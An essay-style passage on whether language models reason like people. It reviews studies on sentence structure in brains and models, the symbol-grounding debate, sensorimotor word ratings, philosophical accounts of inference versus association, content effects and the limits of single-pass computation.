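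Comparisons with people also need to be fair. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." To get the verbs right, a reader has to connect "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", although other nouns are closer. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that several early transformers were nearly perfect at the embedded verb ("holds") when "near the cabinet" was left out, but did worse than chance when it was included. People generally did better than the models on these longer sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. Given two example sentences, a model with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion outperformed them on almost all the constructions.

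Lappin nevertheless thinks that models process language in strikingly different ways from people. For example, he cites experiments in which people and models rate how natural a sentence sounds. People's ratings move towards the middle of the scale if they first read some other text, but hardly do so if they first see a picture. The models' ratings do move towards the middle after a picture. Lappin suggests that people can set the picture aside while they judge the sentence, whereas a model processes it as part of the context. This difference in procedure has more to do with attention and memory than with how sentences get their structure.

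Other researchers have looked inside networks for something like symbols. When a text describes several people or things, some language models tag each one and give the same tag to whatever belongs with it. For example, if Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model would add one vector to its representations of "Ann" and "Paris" and another to those of "Bob" and "Rome". It can then match the tags to work out where Bob lives. Millière and Buckner also describe small transformers that learned to use their vector space as a kind of addressable memory for the values of variables. They describe another in which some attention heads passed along position information while others retrieved the right argument for a function.

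These mechanisms are closer to a symbol system than to a bag of associated words. A tag works in much the same way whichever people and cities are involved, as systematicity requires. But the researchers found these mechanisms in specific and often artificial tasks, and a classical symbol system would apply its rules to every symbol. A model may have learned approximate versions of such rules for common purposes and cruder shortcuts for the rest. That possibility doesn't fit either side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma well, and it could be true of people too.

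### Sentence structure in brains and models

Earlier comparisons of models with brain recordings couldn't separate sentence structure from word meaning, because a model can predict the brain's response to a sentence well using only the words it contains. James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki designed a study to separate the two, *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026). James Fodor is not the Jerry Fodor of the 1988 argument.

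The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, using similar words within each group. One group began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some variants added details such as a time or place, and others substituted a new subject, verb or object. The most important variants swapped the roles of the nouns, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment." Thirty people read every sentence four times in a 7-tesla brain scanner.

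For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They also measured how similar the two sentences were in each of several computer models, then correlated each model's similarities with the brain's. A high correlation means that pairs with similar brain activity also tend to be similar in the model. Separately, 502 other people rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

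Across all 5,778 pairs, every type of model correlated positively with brain activity, since most pairs had few words in common and were easy to tell apart. The 918 pairs from within the same group were more informative. For these, the table gives the models' correlations with activity in the brain's language network and with people's ratings.

| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with brain patterns | Correlation with people's ratings |
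|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer embeddings (average result for five models) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Static word embeddings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The model in the last row compares agent with agent and patient with patient, much as the columns of the matrices above allow. The averaged embeddings ignore word order, so they treat swapped sentences as nearly identical. The transformers also represent swapped sentences as too similar, though less so. The gap between the transformers and the role-based model was consistent enough across participants that chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the researchers had predicted it before the experiment. They concluded that the brain builds the roles into its representation of a sentence in a way transformers do not.

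All of these correlations with the brain are small, however. The role model's correlation of 0.070 means that it accounts for about half a percent of the variation in brain similarity. Noise in the scans keeps the figures low, as in Caucheteux and King's study. More worryingly, people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain patterns, which put them between the transformers and the role model. If human judgements of meaning don't match human brain patterns on this measure, a transformer's failure to match those patterns is weak evidence that it represents meaning in a non-human way.

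Fodor and colleagues suggest that the two groups were doing different things. The raters compared two sentences shown together, while the people in the scanner read one at a time. That may well be the reason, but it would also mean that what counts as similar depends on the task, for people as well as for models.

The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments on the first version of *When word order matters*. One reviewer objected that a transformer might represent sentence structure even if that structure doesn't show up in the overall similarity of two vectors. The researchers agreed and said their claim was only about the geometry of the representations. Another reviewer pointed out that the study used different similarity measures for different types of model, and that changing the measure could turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The researchers accepted this as a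 limitation that is hard to avoid when comparing vectors with graphs. The same reviewer worried that the brain patterns might partly reflect how the sentences looked on the screen, since the graph model matched the visual cortex best. In the revised version, the models' ranking stayed the same after the researchers controlled for activity in the visual cortex.

The role model itself depended on a transformer, because Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the agent, the patient and the other roles in each sentence. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's on the closely matched pairs, higher than for any model in the table. So GPT-4 could work out who did what to whom. The embeddings tested came from other transformers, but the result still shows that a weakness in sentence embeddings doesn't necessarily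 limit what a transformer can do.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for this information inside four models that had only been pretrained, to find out what a model can learn from word prediction alone. Three learned by predicting the next word. The fourth, BERT, is an older model that reads a whole sentence at once and learned by filling in missing words.

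The first experiment compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with one that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and one that has the same form but reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the sentence with the roles reversed. People instead rated the two sentences with the same meaning as more alike.

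The overall comparison could have missed the roles if they were stored in a small part of the vector. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 more varied sentences, such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman." They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, then tested the classifiers on sentence patterns that were not in the training data. Most of the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to more than 99% depending on the sentence patterns.

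The attention heads gave a different result. The researchers trained classifiers on how strongly each of BERT's heads linked the verb and nouns to one another. With the best head, the classifier was right 79% of the time. As a rough comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than ones with reversed roles. In the best head, verbs generally gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, in both active and passive sentences. BERT had therefore learned to identify roles from word prediction alone, even though roles had little influence on its vector for the whole sentence.

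These models were small or old, and Denning and colleagues deliberately left out post-training, which might change how prominent the roles are. They also asked people to compare sentences but never prompted the models to do the same. Both their main tests and the brain study represented each sentence as a single vector, which a transformer doesn't need to do. When a model reaches the end of "The lawyer saved the author", it still has a separate vector for every word, and attention can draw on any of them. If the next sentence begins "The author thanked", the model can use the vector for "lawyer" without having stored the whole event in the vector at the full stop.

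## Whether text alone can give words meaning

A model trained only on text can keep track of who thanked whom in a sentence about a lawyer. Some linguists and philosophers argue that it still can't be thinking about lawyers, because nothing connects its vector for "lawyer" to any actual lawyer. They call this kind of connection grounding.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would give the learner only more Chinese words to look up. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a language model seems to be in the same position, because replacing symbols with vectors only connects numbers to other numbers.

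*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the point about language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the answers itself. It manages small talk, but it has never seen a rope or a coconut, so when a castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help her.

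The argument behind both stories has four steps:

1. A word has meaning only if something links it to the world outside language.
2. Text contains words but not the things they are about.
3. So a system trained only on text cannot learn what any word means.
4. A system that has no meanings cannot think about anything.

Bender and Koller defend the first three steps, and the fourth connects them to reasoning. If the argument works, models differ from people in kind, and radically in Adler's sense, because no amount of extra text would help. Models could still do some reasoning, since a machine can work out that John is married to Mary from the rules for "or" and "not" alone. They would have trouble with content-specific inferences, such as concluding that a wine glass broke when it hit a stone floor.

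Part of the octopus story is out of date. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2 in 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story with an octopus so good that the castaways may never notice the switch. This octopus's replies are no longer evidence that it attaches no meaning to words, so readers have to rely on their intuition.

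Bender and Koller also appealed to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not when they heard recordings. This is good evidence that children need more than a stream of words, but weaker evidence about a learner that has vastly more words.

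### A web of concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) challenges the first step of the argument, arguing that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts. The word "justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to justice. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or sell them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Text contains a lot of information about such roles because people who had the concepts wrote it.

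On this view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people had a concept of water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry made that concept richer. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a text-only model has less complete concepts than a person, which is a difference in degree.

If words get their meaning only from their relations to other words, it is hard to explain what makes a sentence true. A model can learn from text that most people write with their right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. In a mirror image of our world, where people use "right" for what we call left, those sentences would also be true and the words would be related in the same way. So the relations alone can't settle whether "The cup is on your left" is true of a particular table, although seeing a hand labelled "left"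 or "right" would.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that the theory applies most naturally to logical words such as "and" and "not", which don't refer to things in the world. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory included links to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

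### Borrowed reference

The history of a word may determine its meaning where the relations among concepts do not. Those relations could be the same in a mirror image of our world, but the people who wrote the training text lived in our world and used "left" to mean left.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) develop this reply with an example about ants. Some ants happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and a friend called Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke's word refers to Peano, even though the only sentence Luke has ever read about him was wrong, because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Likewise,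 someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

A model trained on the sentence Luke read has the same historical connection to Peano. The text it learned from had that connection, unlike the pattern in the sand, so step 3 doesn't follow from step 2.

But a parrot that picks up Peano's name also has a historical connection to Peano. Luke may differ from the parrot because he intends to use the name as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention could be necessary, though it can't be very sophisticated, because small children use names successfully without any theory of reference. They leave open whether models have it. Millière and Buckner describe two arguments that a model needs no such intention of its own. Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because developers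 build models to continue the patterns of past use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. Neither argument easily explains how a model can introduce a new name, for example for part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters.

Even if the reply succeeds, it shows less than it seems to. On this account, reference is so easy to acquire that being able to refer to something is almost no evidence of how well someone can think about it. Luke's word refers to Peano, but Luke would be very bad at answering questions about Peano's life.

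### Functions from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from theories of how brain states come to be about things. On these theories, some cells in the visual cortex represent edges because they carry information about edges and evolution selected them for doing so. That selection gives the cells a function, so they can misrepresent, as when an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge.

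A model's internal states carry information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, just as most people's knowledge of enriched uranium comes from others. Showing that these states also have a function that involves the world is harder, because the next-token objective concerns only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training gives them such a function. When developers reward the more factually accurate of two answers, they select for internal states that help the model get facts right, so those states can then be wrong about the world as well as about the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can also produce such a function in limited domains, as with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

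The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, because many simple organisms have meaningful internal states. A more serious worry is that the reward depends on what the human judges believe. If they share a misconception, training will favour it, making it less clear whether the model's states are about the facts or about people's opinions of them.

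The account also has an odd consequence, which its defenders accept. If an untrained network's random weights happened to exactly match those of a trained model, it would give the same answers through the same calculations, but its states would mean nothing, because no training had given them a function. Two systems could therefore be strongly equivalent even though only one was grounded. Grounding in this sense depends on a system's history, as it does for Mandelkern and Linzen, and lacking it would not by itself change how the system reasons.

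A missing link to the world can affect how a model reasons only by affecting what the model has learned. Ellie Pavlick, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), treats this effect as something to measure. If grounded and ungrounded systems end up with the same representations, there is little reason to think grounding matters for explaining thought.

### Ratings of flowers and justice

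In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven scales, such as how exciting each word is or how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience things through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, they might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by using their torso.

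The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the people, four times each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Because people disagree with each other, the standard was how well one person's ratings matched another's. The table shows the number of scales on which there was no evidence that a model matched individual people less well than they matched each other.

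| Model | Trained on images | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models therefore met the standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movements. This pattern roughly fits the grounding argument, except that the argument implies text-only models should have no meanings at all, and these models did reasonably well on the general scales.

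Training on images seemed to help. For each scale, Xu and colleagues calculated how closely people's ratings followed their ratings for vision. The link was strong for how easy a thing is to imagine and close to zero for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most strongly linked to vision, and the strength of the link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. But the newer models differed from the older ones in more than image training, and the companies released few details of how they trained them, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

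GPT-4's results for touch are the hardest to reconcile with a strict version of the argument. Its ratings for touch matched individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings matched each other, though it had never touched anything. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from images may carry over to touch, since people's ratings for the two are related. They also suggest that the results for movements may be poor either because people seldom describe movements in writing or because a learner needs a body to represent them. If the first explanation is right, text does contain some of the information, and the gap would again be one of degree.

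*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a finding by Wu, Conde and colleagues that training a model further on some of the human ratings substantially improves its own sensorimotor ratings. The model may already have had most of the relevant knowledge and needed to learn how to use the scale, or the human ratings may have supplied missing knowledge that people get through their bodies. All these studies test whether a model can report what people experience, not whether it can reason about smells or movements.

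### Colour without sight

Like language models trained only on text, people blind from birth learn about colours without seeing them. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Most of this knowledge probably comes from language, because nobody can feel or hear that a banana is yellow.

Models can learn a lot about colour in the same way. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that language models can reproduce the associations people make between colours and adjectives. Piantadosi and Hill describe research in which a model trained only on text recovered the main features of how colours are arranged by similarity. In another study, models given a few examples linking colour names to actual colours could align the rest of their colour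 words with the real ones, much as one look at a hand would show which side is left and which is right.

No one would say that a blind person's word "yellow" is meaningless or that blind people reason about colours in a different kind of way. So a person can have a concept without the sense that seems most relevant to it. But a blind person has touched and tasted bananas, and has a body and four other senses to ground the rest of the language. A text-only model has none of these. Mandelkern and Linzen try to cover this case with a character called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. They may be right, but Izzy is imaginary, and the example is about reference, not about how well Izzy could think about bananas.

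### Whether images and tools close the gap

Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory input. In *Language writ large* (2025), he still maintains that language models completely lack this grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that adding sensory input would solve the problem. A model represents a picture of a dog as another set of vectors, so linking it to the vector for "dog" connects two representations without explaining what connects either of them to dogs. They conclude that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, though they allow that a photograph may give more direct access to some properties, such as shape, than a description does.

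Bender and Koller thought a system could conceivably learn some meaning if its training data paired words with pictures. But they argued that a model trained on text and a separate set of unlabelled photos still couldn't say how many dogs in a picture were jumping.

A model that can use pictures may still not use them as people do. In the sentence-rating experiment that Lappin cites, Jang and colleagues (2026) used sentences published after the models' training dates and made some of them awkward by running them through machine translation. Without a picture, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. Adding a picture shifted the models' ratings, even when it had nothing to do with the sentence, but hardly affected people's. This is a real difference in processing, but it doesn't show that pictures fail to connect a model's words to things.

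Developers train the leading 2026 models on images as well as text and let them act through tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code. Step 2 of the argument is false of these models, so the argument applies only to systems trained only on text. Even for those systems, it succeeds only if the replies about concepts and borrowed reference fail. The reply about factual accuracy also applies to a text-only chatbot that has had the right post-training, but not to its base model.

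Tools make the most difference when the subject matter is itself on a computer. Bender and Koller also considered a model that was trained on Java programs but never shown one running. They argued that it couldn't learn what the programs do, but conceded that tests pairing inputs with correct outputs would provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them. A current model can write a program, run it and read the result, which is how human programmers find out what their code does. It can learn about coconuts from photographs and descriptions, but it still depends on what people have written for how heavy one feels or how it smells when it splits open.

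## Inference, association and written-out reasoning

People sometimes move from one thought to another by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. At other times they infer, as when they hear that it rained all night and conclude that the ground is wet. Critics often say that language models only associate. If so, models could differ from people in how they reason even if their words were connected to the world.

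### What counts as an inference

Here is an argument with an unbelievable conclusion:

1. All mammals live on land.
2. Whales are mammals.
3. Therefore whales live on land.

The argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The conclusion can still be false because the first premise is false. If someone is asked whether the argument is valid and correctly answers "yes", whether they inferred that answer depends on how inference is defined.

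The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed one of the most demanding definitions of inference. Under its Taking Condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. A person meets this condition if they answer "yes" because they see that the whale premises guarantee the conclusion, but not if they answer "yes" because the last three answers were "no".

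Much everyday inference seems too quick to require that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian discusses cases like the step from rain to wet ground, in which the conclusion seems to come automatically, without any separate thought about whether the evidence supports it. The requirement also threatens an endless regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, it looks like an extra premise, and the thinker would then need another belief about whether the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion. *Inference and the taking condition* responds by treating taking as part of what it is to believe something. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we can understand inference without this requirement.

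The Taking Condition makes it hard to test whether a language model infers. Millière and Buckner point out that if models have no beliefs, they can't reason on a definition like Boghossian's, whatever calculations they perform. The dispute is then about whether models have beliefs, and evidence about the procedures they use hardly bears on that.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from content-independent steps, a distinction that researchers can test more directly. A content-specific step is reliable only because of what it is about. For example, an image classifier that labels certain pixel patterns "train" is usually right only because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains. A content-independent step works the same way on any subject. Shea's example is "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow,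 therefore Abe flies", which could be about any animal and any ability.

On the whale argument, a content-specific step from "whales" to "the sea" would give the wrong answer, "no". A content-independent step would give "yes", and just as easily if the argument used made-up words like "wugs" and "blickets".

At the lowest level, every neural network is content-independent, because a chip multiplies matrices in the same way whatever the numbers represent. Shea applies the distinction one level up, to the patterns of activity that represent trains or sparrows. He doesn't think content-specific steps are simply inferior, because they take a lot of learning but very little computation, and people use concepts in steps of both kinds.

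Cameron Buckner proposes the most lenient standard for inference, meant to cover animals and infants as well as adults. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes his example of lions that rarely hunt giraffes, because giraffes can kick them, but have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness judges that the scene resembles earlier ones where attacking was safe. Buckner counts this as an inference because she interprets the same animal differently depending on the context. On this view, inference is a refined form of association, so the two differ in degree.

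| Standard | What an inference requires | Judging the whale argument valid |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | Taking the premises to support the conclusion, and drawing it for that reason | The reasoner sees that the premises guarantee the conclusion |
| Shea's content-independent step | A procedure that works whatever the premises are about | The reasoner would treat wugs in the same way as whales |
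| Buckner | A flexible judgement of similarity that takes context into account | The reasoner recognises an argument like others that were valid |

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (both philosophers) have argued that ChatGPT doesn't think at all. Their argument, in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think* (2024), has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
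3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

The two premises are consistent. Together they imply that ChatGPT isn't thinking, because if it were, it would be both rational and not rational. A system is "rational" in this sense if it usually infers correctly, meaning that the beliefs it starts from entail or support the ones it ends up with.

To support premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a system that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think it would be better to call this system a non-thinker than a hopelessly irrational thinker. They intend the premise as a rule with exceptions, so it allows for the many known biases in human reasoning.

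Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a system that is irrational in this sense makes incorrect inferences, and that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong still accepts that the pupil made one. Since inferring is a way of thinking, an irrational system thinks. They argue that this holds on several theories of inference, including one by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. On that theory, an inference is a step that happens because sentence-like representations fit a rule built into the system. The rule can be a bad one, such as one that leads from "If it's a dog, it's a mammal" and "It's a mammal" to "It's a dog."

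This reply is convincing for a system that we already know makes inferences. But Stoljar and Zhang's imaginary system never gets anything right, and it's hard to say what would make its steps inferences rather than just a sequence of states. One possible answer is a built-in rule, but researchers would need to examine how a system works to find out whether it has one, and the argument from rationality was supposed to make that unnecessary.

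Premise 2 relies on Stoljar and Zhang's view that a model's evidence could only consist of facts about words, such as how often "yellow" follows "bananas are". On their view, a model that concluded from this that bananas are yellow would be confusing a word with a fruit. Millière and Buckner reply that the premise is less compelling if a model's internal states can represent things outside language, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue they can. Even if a model's evidence is only about words, it can support conclusions about the world. For example, a historian who finds that parish records mention wolves less and less often has some evidence that wolves were disappearing. The argument also leaves open that a model might think rationally about words alone.

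### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that language models, if they think at all, are probably arational thinkers that only associate. Something is arational, rather than irrational, if standards of rationality don't apply to it. Rocks, for example, are arational because they don't think.

They distinguish inference from association by what can change the step from one thought to the next. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish, may feel sick at the smell long afterwards, even if they learn that somebody had poisoned that plate. By contrast, someone who infers from an empty desk that a colleague is ill will usually change their mind on hearing that the colleague is on holiday. Reasons can change an inference, but only two kinds of conditioning can change an association. Extinction weakens it by repeatedly presenting one item without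 the other, such as a bell without food. Counterconditioning pairs an item with something of the opposite value, as when a dog that likes leaving the yard gets a shock each time it tries.

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider four ways of changing what a language model does:

- **More pretraining.** If a model has only ever seen "sleep" followed by "furiously", training on Wikipedia will gradually weaken the link. They classify this as extinction.
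- **Training on human ratings.** If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. They classify this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing the temperature.** This doesn't target any particular step, so they set it aside.
- **Chatting.** A user can tell the model something, and its answers change.

They admit that conversation is the difficult case. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, a model can work out that 4 → 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that a user's message can't change a model by giving it a reason. They hold that a system has to believe a reason to act on it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. The weights don't change during a conversation, so they conclude that the model acquires no new beliefs from it.

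It seems too strict to require that beliefs be stored in long-term memory. Some people with amnesia can't form new long-term memories, yet they can follow a conversation and draw conclusions from what they've just heard. It would be odd to say that they believe none of it. A model's keys and values store what a user has said for the length of the conversation, and they affect its later answers much as a short-lived belief would.

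The test also treats how a step changes as evidence of how it works, which can be misleading. The small network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle learned to do so through ordinary training, with the same kind of weight adjustments that had earlier made it memorise answers. If every such adjustment counts as conditioning, then conditioning can produce a general procedure for addition, and showing that a model was conditioned doesn't show that it only associates.

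In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Floridi, Morley and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about abduction, which is inference to a plausible explanation, such as concluding from wet ground that it rained. They argue that models generate explanations from learned associations, and seem to perform abduction because their training texts contain human patterns of reasoning. That is a reasonable account of the patterns' origin, but people also learn many patterns of reasoning from other people, so the origin of a pattern doesn't settle whether using it is inference.

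Gottlieb and colleagues call models' thinking associative to describe a difference in how models think, and they say explicitly that they don't mean it is worse. We call a person's jump from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer" a thought, even though it is associative too.

### How content affects people and models

Psychologists have found for decades that people's answers can depend on what a problem is about when only its form should matter. Critics often cite these content effects in language models. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. They also do badly on the abstract form of a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the rule "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other"? The answer is D and 7, but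 many people choose D and 3. When the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, far more people realise they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on syllogisms (arguments like the one about whales), the Wason task and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. As Millière and Buckner report, the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also believable, and showed biases similar to people's when it wasn't. The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

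People are swayed by content too, so this bias doesn't show that a model can't reason, unless people can't either. It also doesn't show that models and people share a procedure, since a model could have picked up the bias from its training text. But the bias could have the same source in both, if content-specific associations interfere with a content-independent step. To test that in a model, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

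Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with a transformer trained on simple programs. If a program contains the lines "a = 4", "b = a" and "c = b", the transformer has to follow the chain back to find that c is 4. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to content. Later it developed a general mechanism. Specialised attention heads passed information along the chain, whichever variables and values were involved. The researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal states and observing the effect on its answers. This is a content-independent step in Shea's sense, and hard to describe as an association between two particular things. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers don't handle variables this way, but if this one does, the design doesn't prevent it.

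The transformer learned from artificial programs, so the result shows only what the design makes possible. In models trained on ordinary text, G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a circuit that handles syllogisms regardless of their content, though knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. On the whale argument, for example, this circuit might push the answer towards "valid" while knowledge about whales pushes it towards "invalid". Human concepts also take part in both kinds of step, according to Shea, and people can feel pulled both ways by the same argument. If this is right, it is too simple to say that people infer and models associate.

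### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue for a much broader difference. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a stage in a language model, and describe a "fault line" at each:

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Information from the senses and other people | A text prompt |
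| Parsing | Perceiving objects, intentions and situations | Cutting text into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Recognising patterns in embeddings |
| Motivation | Emotions, motives and goals | Statistical inference in the network's layers |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning and combining information | Combining context from the text |
| Metacognition | Checking for errors and judging one's own confidence | Forced confidence and made-up facts |
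| Value | Judgement guided by values | Predicting probabilities |

They describe a model's output as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities and nothing pulls the walk towards the truth. They say that what looks like a conclusion is just where the walk ends. They also hold that larger models only make the walk more fluent, so they consider the difference from human thought one of kind.

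"Random walk", like "predicts the next token", describes the model's output but not how it calculates each step. Some of the pairings in the table are also unfair to the models. Cutting text into tokens is only a preliminary step, and the layers that follow work out who did what to whom. Human parsing is better compared with the work of those layers. The difference in grounding is more convincing, at least for models trained only on text.

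Quattrociocchi's group also published experiments in the journal PNAS in 2025. According to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, people and six leading models judged the credibility of hundreds of news sites. The models' verdicts resembled those of experts, but the researchers concluded that the models reached theirs differently, through associations between words. In another experiment, people and models both collected information, selected sources and combined what they found.

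In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes how the researchers asked 50 people and the six models to rate news sources and justify their ratings. Even when a model's rating was close to people's, its justification reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together, whereas people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience. Quattrociocchi concludes that models often match human answers for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

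The experiment doesn't establish that much. It compares stated reasons, which can misdescribe how an answer was reached. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 to explain a sum it had computed quite differently. People and models also started with different information, so their reasons might differ even if both go from evidence to verdict in the same way. Someone who has read a newspaper for years can cite that experience, while a model can't.

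The two accounts also describe people differently. In the Scientific American article, people rely on facts and experience. In the university's summary of the experiment with agents, they use "rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria", which sound more like features of the text than facts about the world. According to the same summary, models respond to words associated with a source's reputation or ideology. Quattrociocchi says that people also consider whether an outlet has a history of careful reporting, so reputation matters to both people and models.

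One published reply to the fault lines disputes the claim that models cannot monitor uncertainty or suspend judgement. It argues that AI systems with suitable protocols do both, and that people and models alike have to act on uncertain evidence once their confidence reaches some threshold. According to the reply, people set that threshold by living with the consequences, while models' thresholds come from statistical patterns, so the two differ in how well calibrated they are. This is a good objection to the word "cannot", but it is less effective against the idea that the processes differ, since a protocol can make a system output "I don't know" without making it reach that answer as a person would.

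### What one pass cannot do

So far, the comparison has mostly concerned single answers. Current models usually write out a chain of thought before answering, and this changes what they can compute.

In a single pass, a transformer can do many calculations at once but only a limited number in sequence. To add up 64 numbers, for example, it could add 32 pairs in one layer, then 16 pairs of the results in the next, and finish in six layers. Other calculations can't be split up like this. Suppose you square 5, keep the remainder after dividing by 77, square that, and so on. The results are 25, 9, 4 and 16, and you need each one to get the next. If the divisor is a huge number whose factors nobody knows, there is no known shortcut to the hundredth result. A model with 61 layers that did one such step per layer would get only as far as the 61st.

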